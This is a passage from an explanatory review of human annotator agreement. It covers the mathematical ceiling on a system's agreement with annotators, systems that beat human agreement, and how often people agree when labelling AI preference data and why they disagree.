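$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A system that has learned which option is more popular can choose it every time. The probability that it matches one randomly picked annotator is

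$$m = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

If 75% of annotators prefer response A, two annotators chosen at random agree 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. A system that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 75% of the time. The system does better because it never gives the less popular answer, which an annotator gives a quarter of the time and which most other annotators disagree with.

The system's rate $m$ is never lower than $a$. An annotator who gives the popular answer matches a colleague with probability $m$, and one who gives the unpopular answer matches with probability $1-m$. The agreement rate $a$ is a weighted average of these two probabilities, so it cannot exceed the larger one, $m$. The gap between $m$ and $a$ is $(1-m)(2m-1)$, which is zero when annotators are unanimous or evenly split and peaks at 12.5 points in the 75% example.

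Some items in a dataset are harder than others. Let $A$ be the average of $a$ over all items, which is ordinary raw agreement, and let $M$ be the average of $m$. $M$ is the ceiling for a system that researchers score against one randomly chosen annotator. It cannot be lower than $A$, because $m$ is at least as high as $a$ on every item. For the upper limit, solving the first equation gives $m = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. This curve flattens as $a$ rises, so for a given $A$, $M$ is highest when every item is equally noisy. Therefore

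$$A \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Three datasets with 80% agreement can have quite different ceilings:

| How annotators divide | Agreement between annotators | Best possible match with one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 88.7% to 11.3% on every item | 80% | 88.7% |
| 75% to 25% on 53.3% of items, unanimous on the rest | 80% | 86.7% |
| Evenly on 40% of items, unanimous on the rest | 80% | 80% |

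The ceiling equals the agreement rate only in the last row, where every item is either obvious or a coin flip. In general, the ceiling is never lower than the agreement rate, and a dataset with less agreement can have a higher ceiling. If annotators agree 75% of the time and every item is equally noisy, the best system can reach 85.4%, which is above the 80% in the last row.

The same formula can be applied to the 71.4% agreement between experts comparing research reports, described in the paper on that work as a "practical upper bound". The ceiling for a system's agreement with one expert at a time would be between 71.4% and 82.7%. The paper's model scored 65.68%, so it would have had between 6 and 17 points left to gain on that test.

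### What the formula assumes

The derivation treats annotators as independent and interchangeable, so that each label is a fresh draw from the same pool of people. If annotators share information that the system lacks, they can agree with each other more often than any system can agree with them. In the extreme case, two annotators toss one coin for each item and both write down the result. They always agree, but a system that can't see the coin matches them only half the time. A shared machine draft could have a milder effect of this kind if the system couldn't see the draft.

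When annotators have different habits, a system that is given the identity of each item's annotator can use those habits to score above $M$. Ratnaparkhi's tagger, for example, could have scored higher if its input had included which Penn annotator tagged each "about".

One limit holds without either assumption. A system can match both annotators when they agree on an item, but at most one when they disagree. Its average agreement with the two therefore cannot exceed $(1+A)/2$, or 90% for annotators who agree on 80% of items. A system can reach that limit if, for example, both annotators are perfectly consistent but one is stricter than the other, and the system's threshold lies between theirs. It then matches both whenever they agree and one whenever they disagree.

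A system also has to learn which answer is popular, and its training data may contain only one person's label for each item. This can be enough. In 1967 Cover and Hart studied a program that copies the label of the most similar training example. With enough data, the copied label is in effect another annotator's answer to the same item, so the program matches people as often as they match each other. Cover and Hart's limit on the program's error rate is the upper bound above in another form. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved this limit without their conditions on the data.

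A program does better by taking the majority label of several similar examples than by copying the label of one. In the first row of the table, copying one label gives an 80% match, a majority of three gives 86%, and the match approaches 88.7% as the number of examples grows. The program can therefore outscore the people who labeled its examples, although none of them was better than the rest.

### Why the ceiling is harder to measure than agreement

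Two labels per item are enough to estimate $A$, but calculating $M$ requires knowing how annotators divide on each item. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates $M$ for two-way labels by averaging, across items, the share of people who choose the less popular option. That average is the lowest error rate any system could achieve, and $M$ is 1 minus that rate. The estimate is unbiased if the shares are exact.

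Shares based on a few labels are only estimates. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two answers on an item, and three of them label it. At least two must agree, so the larger share is either 67% or 100%, and it averages 75%. The true figure is 50%, so a team that based its ceiling on those three labels would set it too high.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error rate on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.41 annotators each. With the emotions sorted into seven classes, the estimate was 25.8% using the observed label shares directly and 39.1% after a standard correction for small samples. The classifier under test had an error rate of 38.8%, so it had 13 points left to gain by the first estimate but had already reached the limit by the second. The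 only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

Inoshita's ceiling also applies to tasks with more than two labels, because it is the average share of annotators who choose the most popular label. With more than two labels, the gap between the ceiling and inter-annotator agreement can exceed 12.5 points. If half of the annotators choose "joy" and the rest divide evenly among ten other emotions, two annotators agree only 27.5% of the time, but a system that answers "joy" matches a randomly chosen annotator 50% of the time. A gold standard made from majority votes or averaged ratings has a different ceiling.

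### Systems that beat the agreement rate

Real systems have scored above the agreement rate between annotators. Boguslav and Cohen asked the literature service that had looked for the claim's origin to look for counterexamples too. It searched Google Scholar for papers that mentioned agreement and F1 close together and found about 100 candidates. Six of these papers, four of them biomedical, described 20 such systems. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in court testimony and spotting misplaced stress in German spoken by French learners.

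For those 20 systems, the median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Boguslav and Cohen also collected systems that had not beaten the annotators. Those systems had a median score of 0.587, although median agreement was about the same, at 0.765. The search was designed to find exceptions, so it can't show how common they are, but one sound exception is enough to disprove a universal claim.

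One paper offers weaker evidence because it measured its system by precision, the share of the system's labels that were correct, which a program can raise by labelling only the easy cases. A contest on building timelines from clinical notes gives better evidence. A third person adjudicated the annotators' disagreements to produce the final labels. Many systems scored at least as high as the agreement between annotators, and a few also scored higher than the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator. Boguslav and Cohen call the second result stronger, and it is a fairer comparison if the systems were also scored against the adjudicated labels.

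Lie detection shows why agreement can be a poor guide to how well a system can do. The annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, and people in general detect lies only slightly better than chance. But whether a witness lied doesn't depend on what annotators think, so if the gold standard records who actually lied, low agreement doesn't limit a program's score. The program can learn signs that people overlook.

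### Simulated annotators

Richie and colleagues ran a simulation to avoid the complications of real data. Each item was a single number $x$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each of two simulated annotators labelled it 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and 0 otherwise, so the labels were nearly certain for extreme values and close to random near zero. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the training labels and compared it with each annotator.

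Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16, respectively. Averaging $a$ and $m$ over the bell curve predicts almost exactly this result, with 58.7% agreement between annotators and a ceiling of 67.5%, so the model had almost no room to improve.

The two simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they were equivalent to one person labelling the test items twice. A model can therefore also agree with a person more often than that person agrees with their own earlier answers.

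A second experiment made the task more realistic in four ways:

- **Different thresholds:** one annotator was more inclined than the other to answer 1.
- **Steadier annotators:** in some runs their answers were less random, which raised agreement.
- **Hidden information:** the annotators used a second number that the model never saw.
- **A noisy model:** in half of the settings, the model sometimes gave the answer it considered less likely.

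The model won in 46 of the 54 combinations. All eight losses came when it lacked the second number, and in seven of them it was also noisy. In the eighth, the model was consistent, the annotators were very steady and had identical thresholds, and the second number counted half as much as the first. Annotators like these make few random errors for a model to avoid, so the missing information lowers the model's agreement with them more than its consistency raises it.

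Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead, because the model learned a threshold between the two and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in the one combination that Richie and colleagues single out as realistic, which had a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a little hidden information.

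Richie and colleagues chose the amounts of hidden information so that models would sometimes beat human agreement and sometimes fall short. A one-variable regression with 1,000 examples is also much easier to train than a system that reads text. The 46 wins therefore don't mean that models usually beat human agreement. The researchers think language systems fell short for decades because the systems missed much of what annotators could see, which made the agreement rate look like an upper limit. They expect more systems to exceed it as models improve.

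### When annotators agree on the wrong answer

A system's agreement with annotators can also differ from its accuracy. Suppose that each item has two possible labels, one of them correct, and that two annotators each choose the correct label 88.7% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 80% of items. A system that is always correct agrees with each of them only 88.7% of the time. But two annotators who are right only 11.3% of the time also agree on 80% of items, since both usually give the same wrong answer. The agreement rate therefore can't show which pair is better.

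Shared mistakes are a more realistic danger than annotators who are nearly always wrong. If every annotator forgets the Finnish treebank's rule for phrases like "in a brown coat", and 10 of 100 test phrases depend on it, the annotators could agree on all 100, but a parser that followed the rule would score only 90% against their labels.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* tries to establish when a system is more accurate than the average annotator even though nobody knows the correct answers. One half of the method is the upper bound on annotators' accuracy, which depends on how many of them there are. For $K$ annotators who agree at rate $A$, it is

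$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)A}{K}}$$

With 80% agreement, the bound falls from 95% for two annotators to 92% for five, and approaches 89% as more are added. The 1 in the formula comes from counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The paper also uses an approximation, $\sqrt{A}$, which leaves out this self-agreement and gives 89% for any number of annotators.

The other half is a lower bound on the system's accuracy. The paper uses the system's score against the annotators' pooled labels as this bound, assuming that when the pooled label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Suppose the pooled label is wrong on 10 of 100 items, and the system is right on seven of these and repeats the mistake on three. Seven right answers are then marked wrong and three wrong answers are marked right, so the system's true accuracy is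 four points above its score. If this lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the system must be more accurate than the average annotator.

Several language models passed this test. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the annotators' bound was 90.4%, or 87.9% by the approximation, and SemBERT scored 91.9%. Allowing for the size of the test set, the method gave at least 99.9% confidence that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator. On sorting film reviews into positive and negative, StructBERT's 97.1% also exceeded both versions of the bound, but the test set was smaller and the confidence was at most 62%. When the reviews were sorted into five categories, no model reached even the lower version.

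These results depend on systems not having learned the annotators' mistakes. The paper checked its assumptions on 100 images with known answers, for which ten people were asked to name the most common colour or shape. Where the majority was wrong about the shape, a weaker program was right 58% of the time and a stronger one 89%. But the programs had learned from separately generated images, not from those people's answers. A language model trained on labels from similar annotators has more opportunity to pick up their errors. If the majority were wrong on ten of 100 items, and the model repeated the mistake on eight of those and was right on two, its score would overstate its accuracy by six points.

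The paper acknowledges that its assumptions can fail, for instance if annotators collude, and recommends collecting some known correct answers to check those assumptions. The comparison is also with an average annotator, a lower standard than an expert. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more generally that serious flaws in language benchmarks distort comparisons between people and models.

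### Does low agreement predict low scores?

The arithmetic gives some support to the weaker claim that systems tend to score poorly where people disagree. For a two-way choice, if annotators agree 60% of the time, even the best possible system can match one annotator at most 72.4% of the time, whereas if they agree 90% of the time, the best possible system can match one at least 90% of the time. A large difference in agreement therefore implies a difference in the best score systems can reach, but a small one may not.

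Boguslav and Cohen found that systems scored higher on tasks where annotators agreed more. The rank correlation (1 means an identical ordering) was 0.807 among the 20 systems that beat the agreement rate and 0.653 among those that did not. Splitting the systems this way inflates both correlations, because all the scores in each group must fall on the same side of their agreement rates. Even if scores and agreement rates were unrelated and evenly spread from 0 to 1, keeping only the systems that beat the agreement rate would produce a correlation of about 0.47. The correlation across all systems, 0.513, is better evidence and still indicates a moderate relationship.

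Richie and colleagues report a similar correlation, 0.48, between agreement and model score in their simplest simulation. Every run in that simulation used the same kind of annotators and items, so the correlation reflects luck in small test sets. When an annotator happened to give more of the likelier answers, both the other annotator and the model matched that annotator more often. The correlation is therefore little help in predicting whether a task with low agreement will be hard for a system.

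*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) supports the weaker claim more directly, using real data. Three annotators labelled each of 1,000 items and were unanimous on 48.5% of them. Agreement was lower on ambiguous items between people, between models, and between people and models. Ambiguity in the items would explain all three results.

Low agreement can also come from the individual annotator. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict each annotator's own ratings, using 46 English datasets on subjects such as politeness and hate speech. Within a dataset, the algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. Annotators who had rated fewer texts were not significantly harder to predict. The measure of disagreement does not distinguish annotators who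 answer carelessly from those who hold a consistent minority view. No algorithm could predict random answers, but a better one might learn the minority view, so some of the error may be due to the algorithms.

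## How often do people agree on which AI response is better?

Two people who independently choose the better of two AI responses usually agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The published figures come from different annotators, kinds of response pairs and answer formats, and either of the last two can change the rate by more than ten points.

### Early figures

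In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired annotators picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time; random guessing would give 25%. The annotators agreed with the researchers less often, on 46% of choices between summaries and 38% of choices about tone.

Later projects mostly asked people to compare two responses at a time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people compare summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into pairs to train the model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for comparing chatbots, and collected votes from 58 people,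 mostly graduate students.

| Project | Whose answers | Format | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Annotators with each other | Better of two | 72% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Better of two | about 63% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who made the training data | Ranking, split into pairs | 72.6% |
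| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of annotators | Ranking, split into pairs | 77.3% |
| MT-Bench first questions, 2023 | Annotators with each other | Better of two, or a tie | 63% |
| The same, without ties | Annotators with each other | Better of two | 81% |

The InstructGPT team screened the people who made its training data, partly for how well they spotted harmful responses. The separate group took no screening test and still agreed more often, so screening annotators does not guarantee higher agreement. The Anthropic figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, and it measures something different from most of the other figures because Anthropic's researchers had not done the same job as the crowdworkers.

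### Three experts on each pair of research reports

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the source of the 71.4% figure, reports a much larger measurement. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, compared each of its 5,651 pairs of reports. The researchers told them to read both reports in full before comparing them, and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. They also shuffled the order of the reports and hid which system had written each one. The experts had to choose one report, with no option to call a tie.

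The paper reports 71.4% agreement between any two experts, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two annotators, was 0.428, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.412 to 0.444.

Those look like three separate findings, but each can be worked out from the others. When three people choose between two reports and are not unanimous, they must split two to one, so exactly one of the three possible pairs of experts agrees. If a share $u$ of items is unanimous, then

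$$A = u + \frac{1-u}{3}$$

With $u$ at 57.8%, this gives 71.9%, half a percentage point above the published figure. The guidelines allowed a fourth vote on some pairs, which might explain the difference. Unanimity of 57.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time.

Kappa follows from raw agreement because the screen shuffled the reports. The better report appeared first about half the time, so experts chose "Report 1" and "Report 2" about equally often. Chance agreement is then 0.5² + 0.5², or one half, and

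$$\kappa = \frac{A - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2A - 1$$

For 71.4% agreement this gives exactly 0.428. On data like these, kappa only puts raw agreement on a different scale.

Without shuffling, kappa could be very different. Suppose the stronger system's report had always come first and experts had chosen it 80% of the time. Chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and the same 71.4% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.106. The experts' judgements would be the same, but kappa would exclude the agreement expected merely because one system usually wins.

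Agreement also varied by topic. The paper reports kappas only, but the formula converts them back, assuming that chance agreement is one half within each topic too:

| Topic | Kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75.2% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 73.8% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 68.6% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67.4% |

The gap between law and the arts looks large in kappa, but it is less than eight points of raw agreement.

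The paper calls 0.428 "moderate agreement", following a widely used verbal scale. Under the stricter rule that Carletta passed on, even tentative conclusions require 0.67. In a balanced two-way choice, 0.67 corresponds to 83.5% raw agreement, and 0.8, the threshold for good reliability, corresponds to 90%. All the two-way figures in the earlier table are below 83.5%.

The published agreement rate of 71.4% is for trained experts after quality control, and they may have agreed less often on their first attempts. Before starting, each expert had to match the team's answers on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs. The team also reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4 and sent pairs that failed an audit to new annotators.

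### Why 71% and 90% are on different scales

The MIT students agreed on 90.33% of heads and relations in newspaper sentences, about 19 points more than the research-report experts' 71.4%. That gap understates the difference because both percentages include agreement by chance. A word in a sentence has many possible heads and relations, so chance agreement on syntax is low, at about 1% in Skjærholt's experiment. Correcting for chance leaves the students at about 0.90 but lowers the research-report experts to 0.43.

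The number of options also matters within preference data. The researchers who picked the best of four texts in 2019 agreed 60% of the time. Chance agreement with four options is 25%, so the corrected value is about 0.47, slightly better than the 0.43 that corresponds to 71.4% agreement on a two-way choice.

Even after correcting for chance, agreement on syntax and agreement on preferences are not fully comparable, because a preference label compares two whole responses while an attachment score counts single words, many of them easy. If each word independently had a 9.67% chance of disagreement, two students would draw identical trees for only about 13% of 20-word sentences. Disagreements tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so the true share is probably higher, but it would still be far below 90%.

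A preference label is more like the choice of whether to attach a phrase such as "with a fork" to the verb or the noun. The three treebank annotators who saw whole sentences matched the treebank's answer 93.2% of the time. Two people with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 87% of cases. Experts therefore seem to agree more about syntax, even when there are only two options. However, the sample was small, and the annotators could settle many cases with a rulebook.

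### When one label dominates

Chance agreement rises above one half when one answer is much more common than the other, whether the judges are people or AIs. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four AI judges label answers to legal questions. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to the documents it relied on, but kappa was only 0.379.

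The judges had labelled 86% of the answers "fully supported", so they would have agreed 74.7% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 84.3% of the time, which is 9.6 of the possible 25.3 points above chance, or a kappa of 0.38. The same agreement rate in a balanced two-way choice would have given a kappa of 0.69.

Kappa isn't always low when one label dominates. On whether the same 1,139 answers were legally correct, chance agreement was again 74.7%, but the judges agreed 94.2% of the time and kappa was 0.771. The dominant label explains why 84.3% agreement on faithfulness gave such a low kappa, but faithfulness scored below correctness because the judges disagreed about it more often, on 15.7% of answers compared with 5.8%.

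For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Their kappa was exactly 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have agreed with the second checker just as often. On a different question, whether a preference applied to a situation, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. This matches 2*A* − 1, the formula for kappa when *A* is the agreement rate and both answers are equally common.

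The sample held almost no rejected pairs, too few to show whether the two checkers would have rejected the same ones. The zero therefore does not mean that they did poor work.

### Which pairs the annotators saw

Agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how large the effect can be. Together with the two-way arithmetic, it converts the gap between two responses' scores into a rate of agreement:

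| Score gap | Share preferring the better response | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The same people could therefore agree on 61% of one set of pairs and 91% of another without labeling the second set more carefully.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar result for agreement among its own researchers. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, but those judgements were no longer independent.

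The research-report team chose hard pairs because a pair with an obvious winner would have taught its model little. It generated several reports for each question, removed those with obvious faults and kept only the best two. The 71.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often the same experts would agree on an ordinary mix of good and bad reports.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, reports human agreement of around 80%. Strong commercial models wrote more of the preferred answers and mid-sized models more of the rejected ones, so many of the pairs may have been easier to judge. The annotators also followed a detailed rubric. The 80% figure comes from a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, or about 67, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

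In the MT-Bench data, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened. These figures exclude ties and measure a model's agreement with people, so they are only indirect evidence of how often people agree with each other.

In one large dataset, experts and crowdworkers did not agree more often when the models that wrote the responses differed more in quality. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers. It sorted the comparisons into three groups by the difference in quality between the models. The majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models and on 51.4% of those between the most unequal ones.

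This may be consistent with the earlier results. The gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between their responses, because a model that is better on average can still write the worse answer to a particular question. Each group also had only two people, so a tie-breaking rule decided many of the "majorities", which could have hidden a trend. But the result suggests that pairing a strong model with a weak one does not reliably produce pairs of responses that people agree on.

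### Ties and strength of preference

The MT-Bench rates of 63% and 81% come from the same people judging the same responses. The first counts "tie" as a third answer, and the second leaves out every case in which either person called a tie. The paper gives the number of votes behind each figure, which makes it possible to estimate what happened in the 721 cases where two people's votes could be compared:

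| The two votes | Cases (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Both preferred the same response | 388 |
| Both called a tie | 66 |
| One called a tie, the other had a preference | 176 |
| They preferred opposite responses | 91 |

In about two-thirds of the disagreements, one person preferred a response and the other called it a tie. The two people preferred different responses in only about 13% of all cases.

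If the format had not allowed ties, and everyone who wanted one had tossed a coin instead, half of the 242 cases involving a tie would have become agreements, and the overall rate would have been about 71%. The same set of opinions can therefore yield an agreement rate of 63%, 71% or 81%, depending on how the researchers handle ties. The 71% figure is close to the 71.4% from the research-report experts, who also had to pick one response.

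Most of the differences between groups in MultiPref also involved ties. Its annotators answered on a five-point scale, and the two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these but named opposite winners on only 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group had called a tie.

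Allowing ties can make agreement look better than it is. *SHARD* (2026) had three online workers judge which of two responses was more helpful, with a tie allowed, on 50 pairs. Kappa was 0.48, and all three workers gave different answers on only one pair. If they had picked among the three options at random with equal probability, they would all have differed on about 22% of pairs. But three different answers require one worker to choose a tie, so if the workers rarely did, such splits would be rare even if they agreed poorly.

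People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, some experts never called a tie, while one did on 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group. The research-report team banned ties after borderline pairs became the noisiest part of the data in pilot studies, though a ban does not remove the uncertainty about those pairs.

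Asking people how strongly they prefer a response keeps some of the information that a forced choice discards. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Nobody else could judge these pairs for them, so the researchers measured test-retest consistency instead of agreement between people. Ten people repeated 75 judgements three days later without seeing their first answers, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

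When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few repeats it could be due to chance. The researchers still kept only the 291 "much better" pairs for their reward model, so its 72.8% accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

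### Rating one response or comparing two

Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to be more consistent when choosing between two responses than when scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators came from a graduate computer science course. Two of them judged each item, using both formats at different times. They rated each response from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they chose A, B or neither and said how much better their choice was.

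The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response each person had scored higher:

| | Preferences from ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one "neither" | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Weighted kappa treats opposite choices as a bigger disagreement than one person preferring a response and the other choosing "neither". By that measure, agreement was almost equal in the two formats. Direct comparison produced more exact matches but also more opposite choices (19% compared with 14%). More frequent equal scores in the ratings would explain both differences, since equal scores count as "neither".

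In the study of aesthetic judgements, experts agreed more closely with the group's consensus when they compared items directly than when they rated them. The rank correlation between each expert and the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts also used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Two people can rank every response identically and still give different ratings if one is stricter, so agreement on ratings can understate how much they agree on which response is better.

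Such differences may have contributed to the low agreement in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), in which 468 online workers rated 900 responses on how well an assistant supported the user's control over their own decisions. Alpha between each person's ratings and the average of the others' was 0.320. This figure is not comparable to the kappas above, because an average of several people's ratings varies less than one person's.

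Changing the format also changed people's answers. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, a person's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. The items people disagreed on were also mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. But nobody in the experiment repeated the same format, so part of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, like that of the ChatGPT users who repeated their comparisons after three days.

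## Why do people disagree about AI responses, and is there a correct label?

Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response uses 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators disagreed about which was better, but we can't tell why from the disagreement alone. Some may prefer detail and others brevity, or an annotator may have had no preference and just picked one.

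### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the necklace example in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of two preference datasets, MultiPref (which Jha reanalysed) and HelpSteer2. Three to five people scored each HelpSteer2 response from 1 to 5, and Zhang's team converted the scores into preferences. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. This covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

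The team read 100 disputed pairs from each collection and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 new pairs from each collection. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
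|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The request has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Saying that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
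| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false statement or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The necklace pair is an example of a dispute about style. The example of an underspecified task is a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. For refusals, the example is a user who asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other listed some. The example of an error is an answer to a number theory question. It recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers, for a different problem. An annotator who didn't know the method could easily miss the mistake.

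Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence for taste is stronger than their evidence against annotator error. Their "errors" class covers mistakes by the AI that some annotators missed or took more seriously than others did. No class covers annotators who misread a response or pressed the wrong button.

The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and they read only disputed pairs. Responses can differ in length even when annotators agree on which is better, so a difference in length may not have caused the disagreement. The samples were also small, at 50 to 100 pairs, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 points.

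Syntactic annotation looks very different, since slips and missing information caused most of the SUSANNE experts' tagging disagreements. But Babarczy and colleagues could recognise a mistake because a written rule determined the correct tag. For example, one expert tagged "HNC" as an organisation's name. It stands for Higher National Certificate, a qualification, so the tag was wrong whatever the expert thought.

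No rule determines whether 356 words about necklaces is too many. If an annotator chose the long response by accident, a researcher reading the pair later would notice the difference in length and might record the disagreement as a difference in taste. Taste probably matters more for AI responses than for syntax, but mistakes are also harder to detect in AI responses, so comparing the two studies can't show how much more taste matters.

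### Four readings of a disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the data, the task or the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. For a single disputed pair of responses, four explanations are worth distinguishing because they predict different things:

| Explanation | Example | If the same person answers again | If the instructions become clearer |
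|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator confuses response A with response B | Usually corrects the mistake | Little changes |
| Unclear instruction | Nobody said whether brevity counts, so each annotator decides | Usually gives the same answer | Agreement rises |
| Difference in taste or values | One person wants detail and another does not | Usually gives the same answer | People still differ, though a rule may make them label alike |
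| No settled preference | An annotator doesn't mind which response wins | Often changes the answer | A rule may produce consistent labels, but no preference |

Clear criteria can produce high agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs using four criteria, choosing either side or one of two kinds of tie. All three gave the same answer on 70 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, well above the 0.428 for the experts who compared research reports. The paper concludes that the labels are "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste".

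The evidence does not fully support that claim. High agreement shows that people can apply the same criteria, but the criteria may still be a matter of taste.

### Labels without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models on such labels. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on many policy questions, many people's answers had almost no relation to the answers they gave months later. He called these answers non-attitudes because people seemed to answer without having an opinion.

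Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no preference but answers because the task requires it. The answer tends to change when the question is the same. Developers should exclude these labels or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. The answer tends to change with the wording. Developers should ask the question more carefully.
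- **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a problem with the task, such as an annotator who did not read the response. Developers should fix the task or screen annotators.
- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, and usually stays the same over time and across wordings. Developers should train on it.

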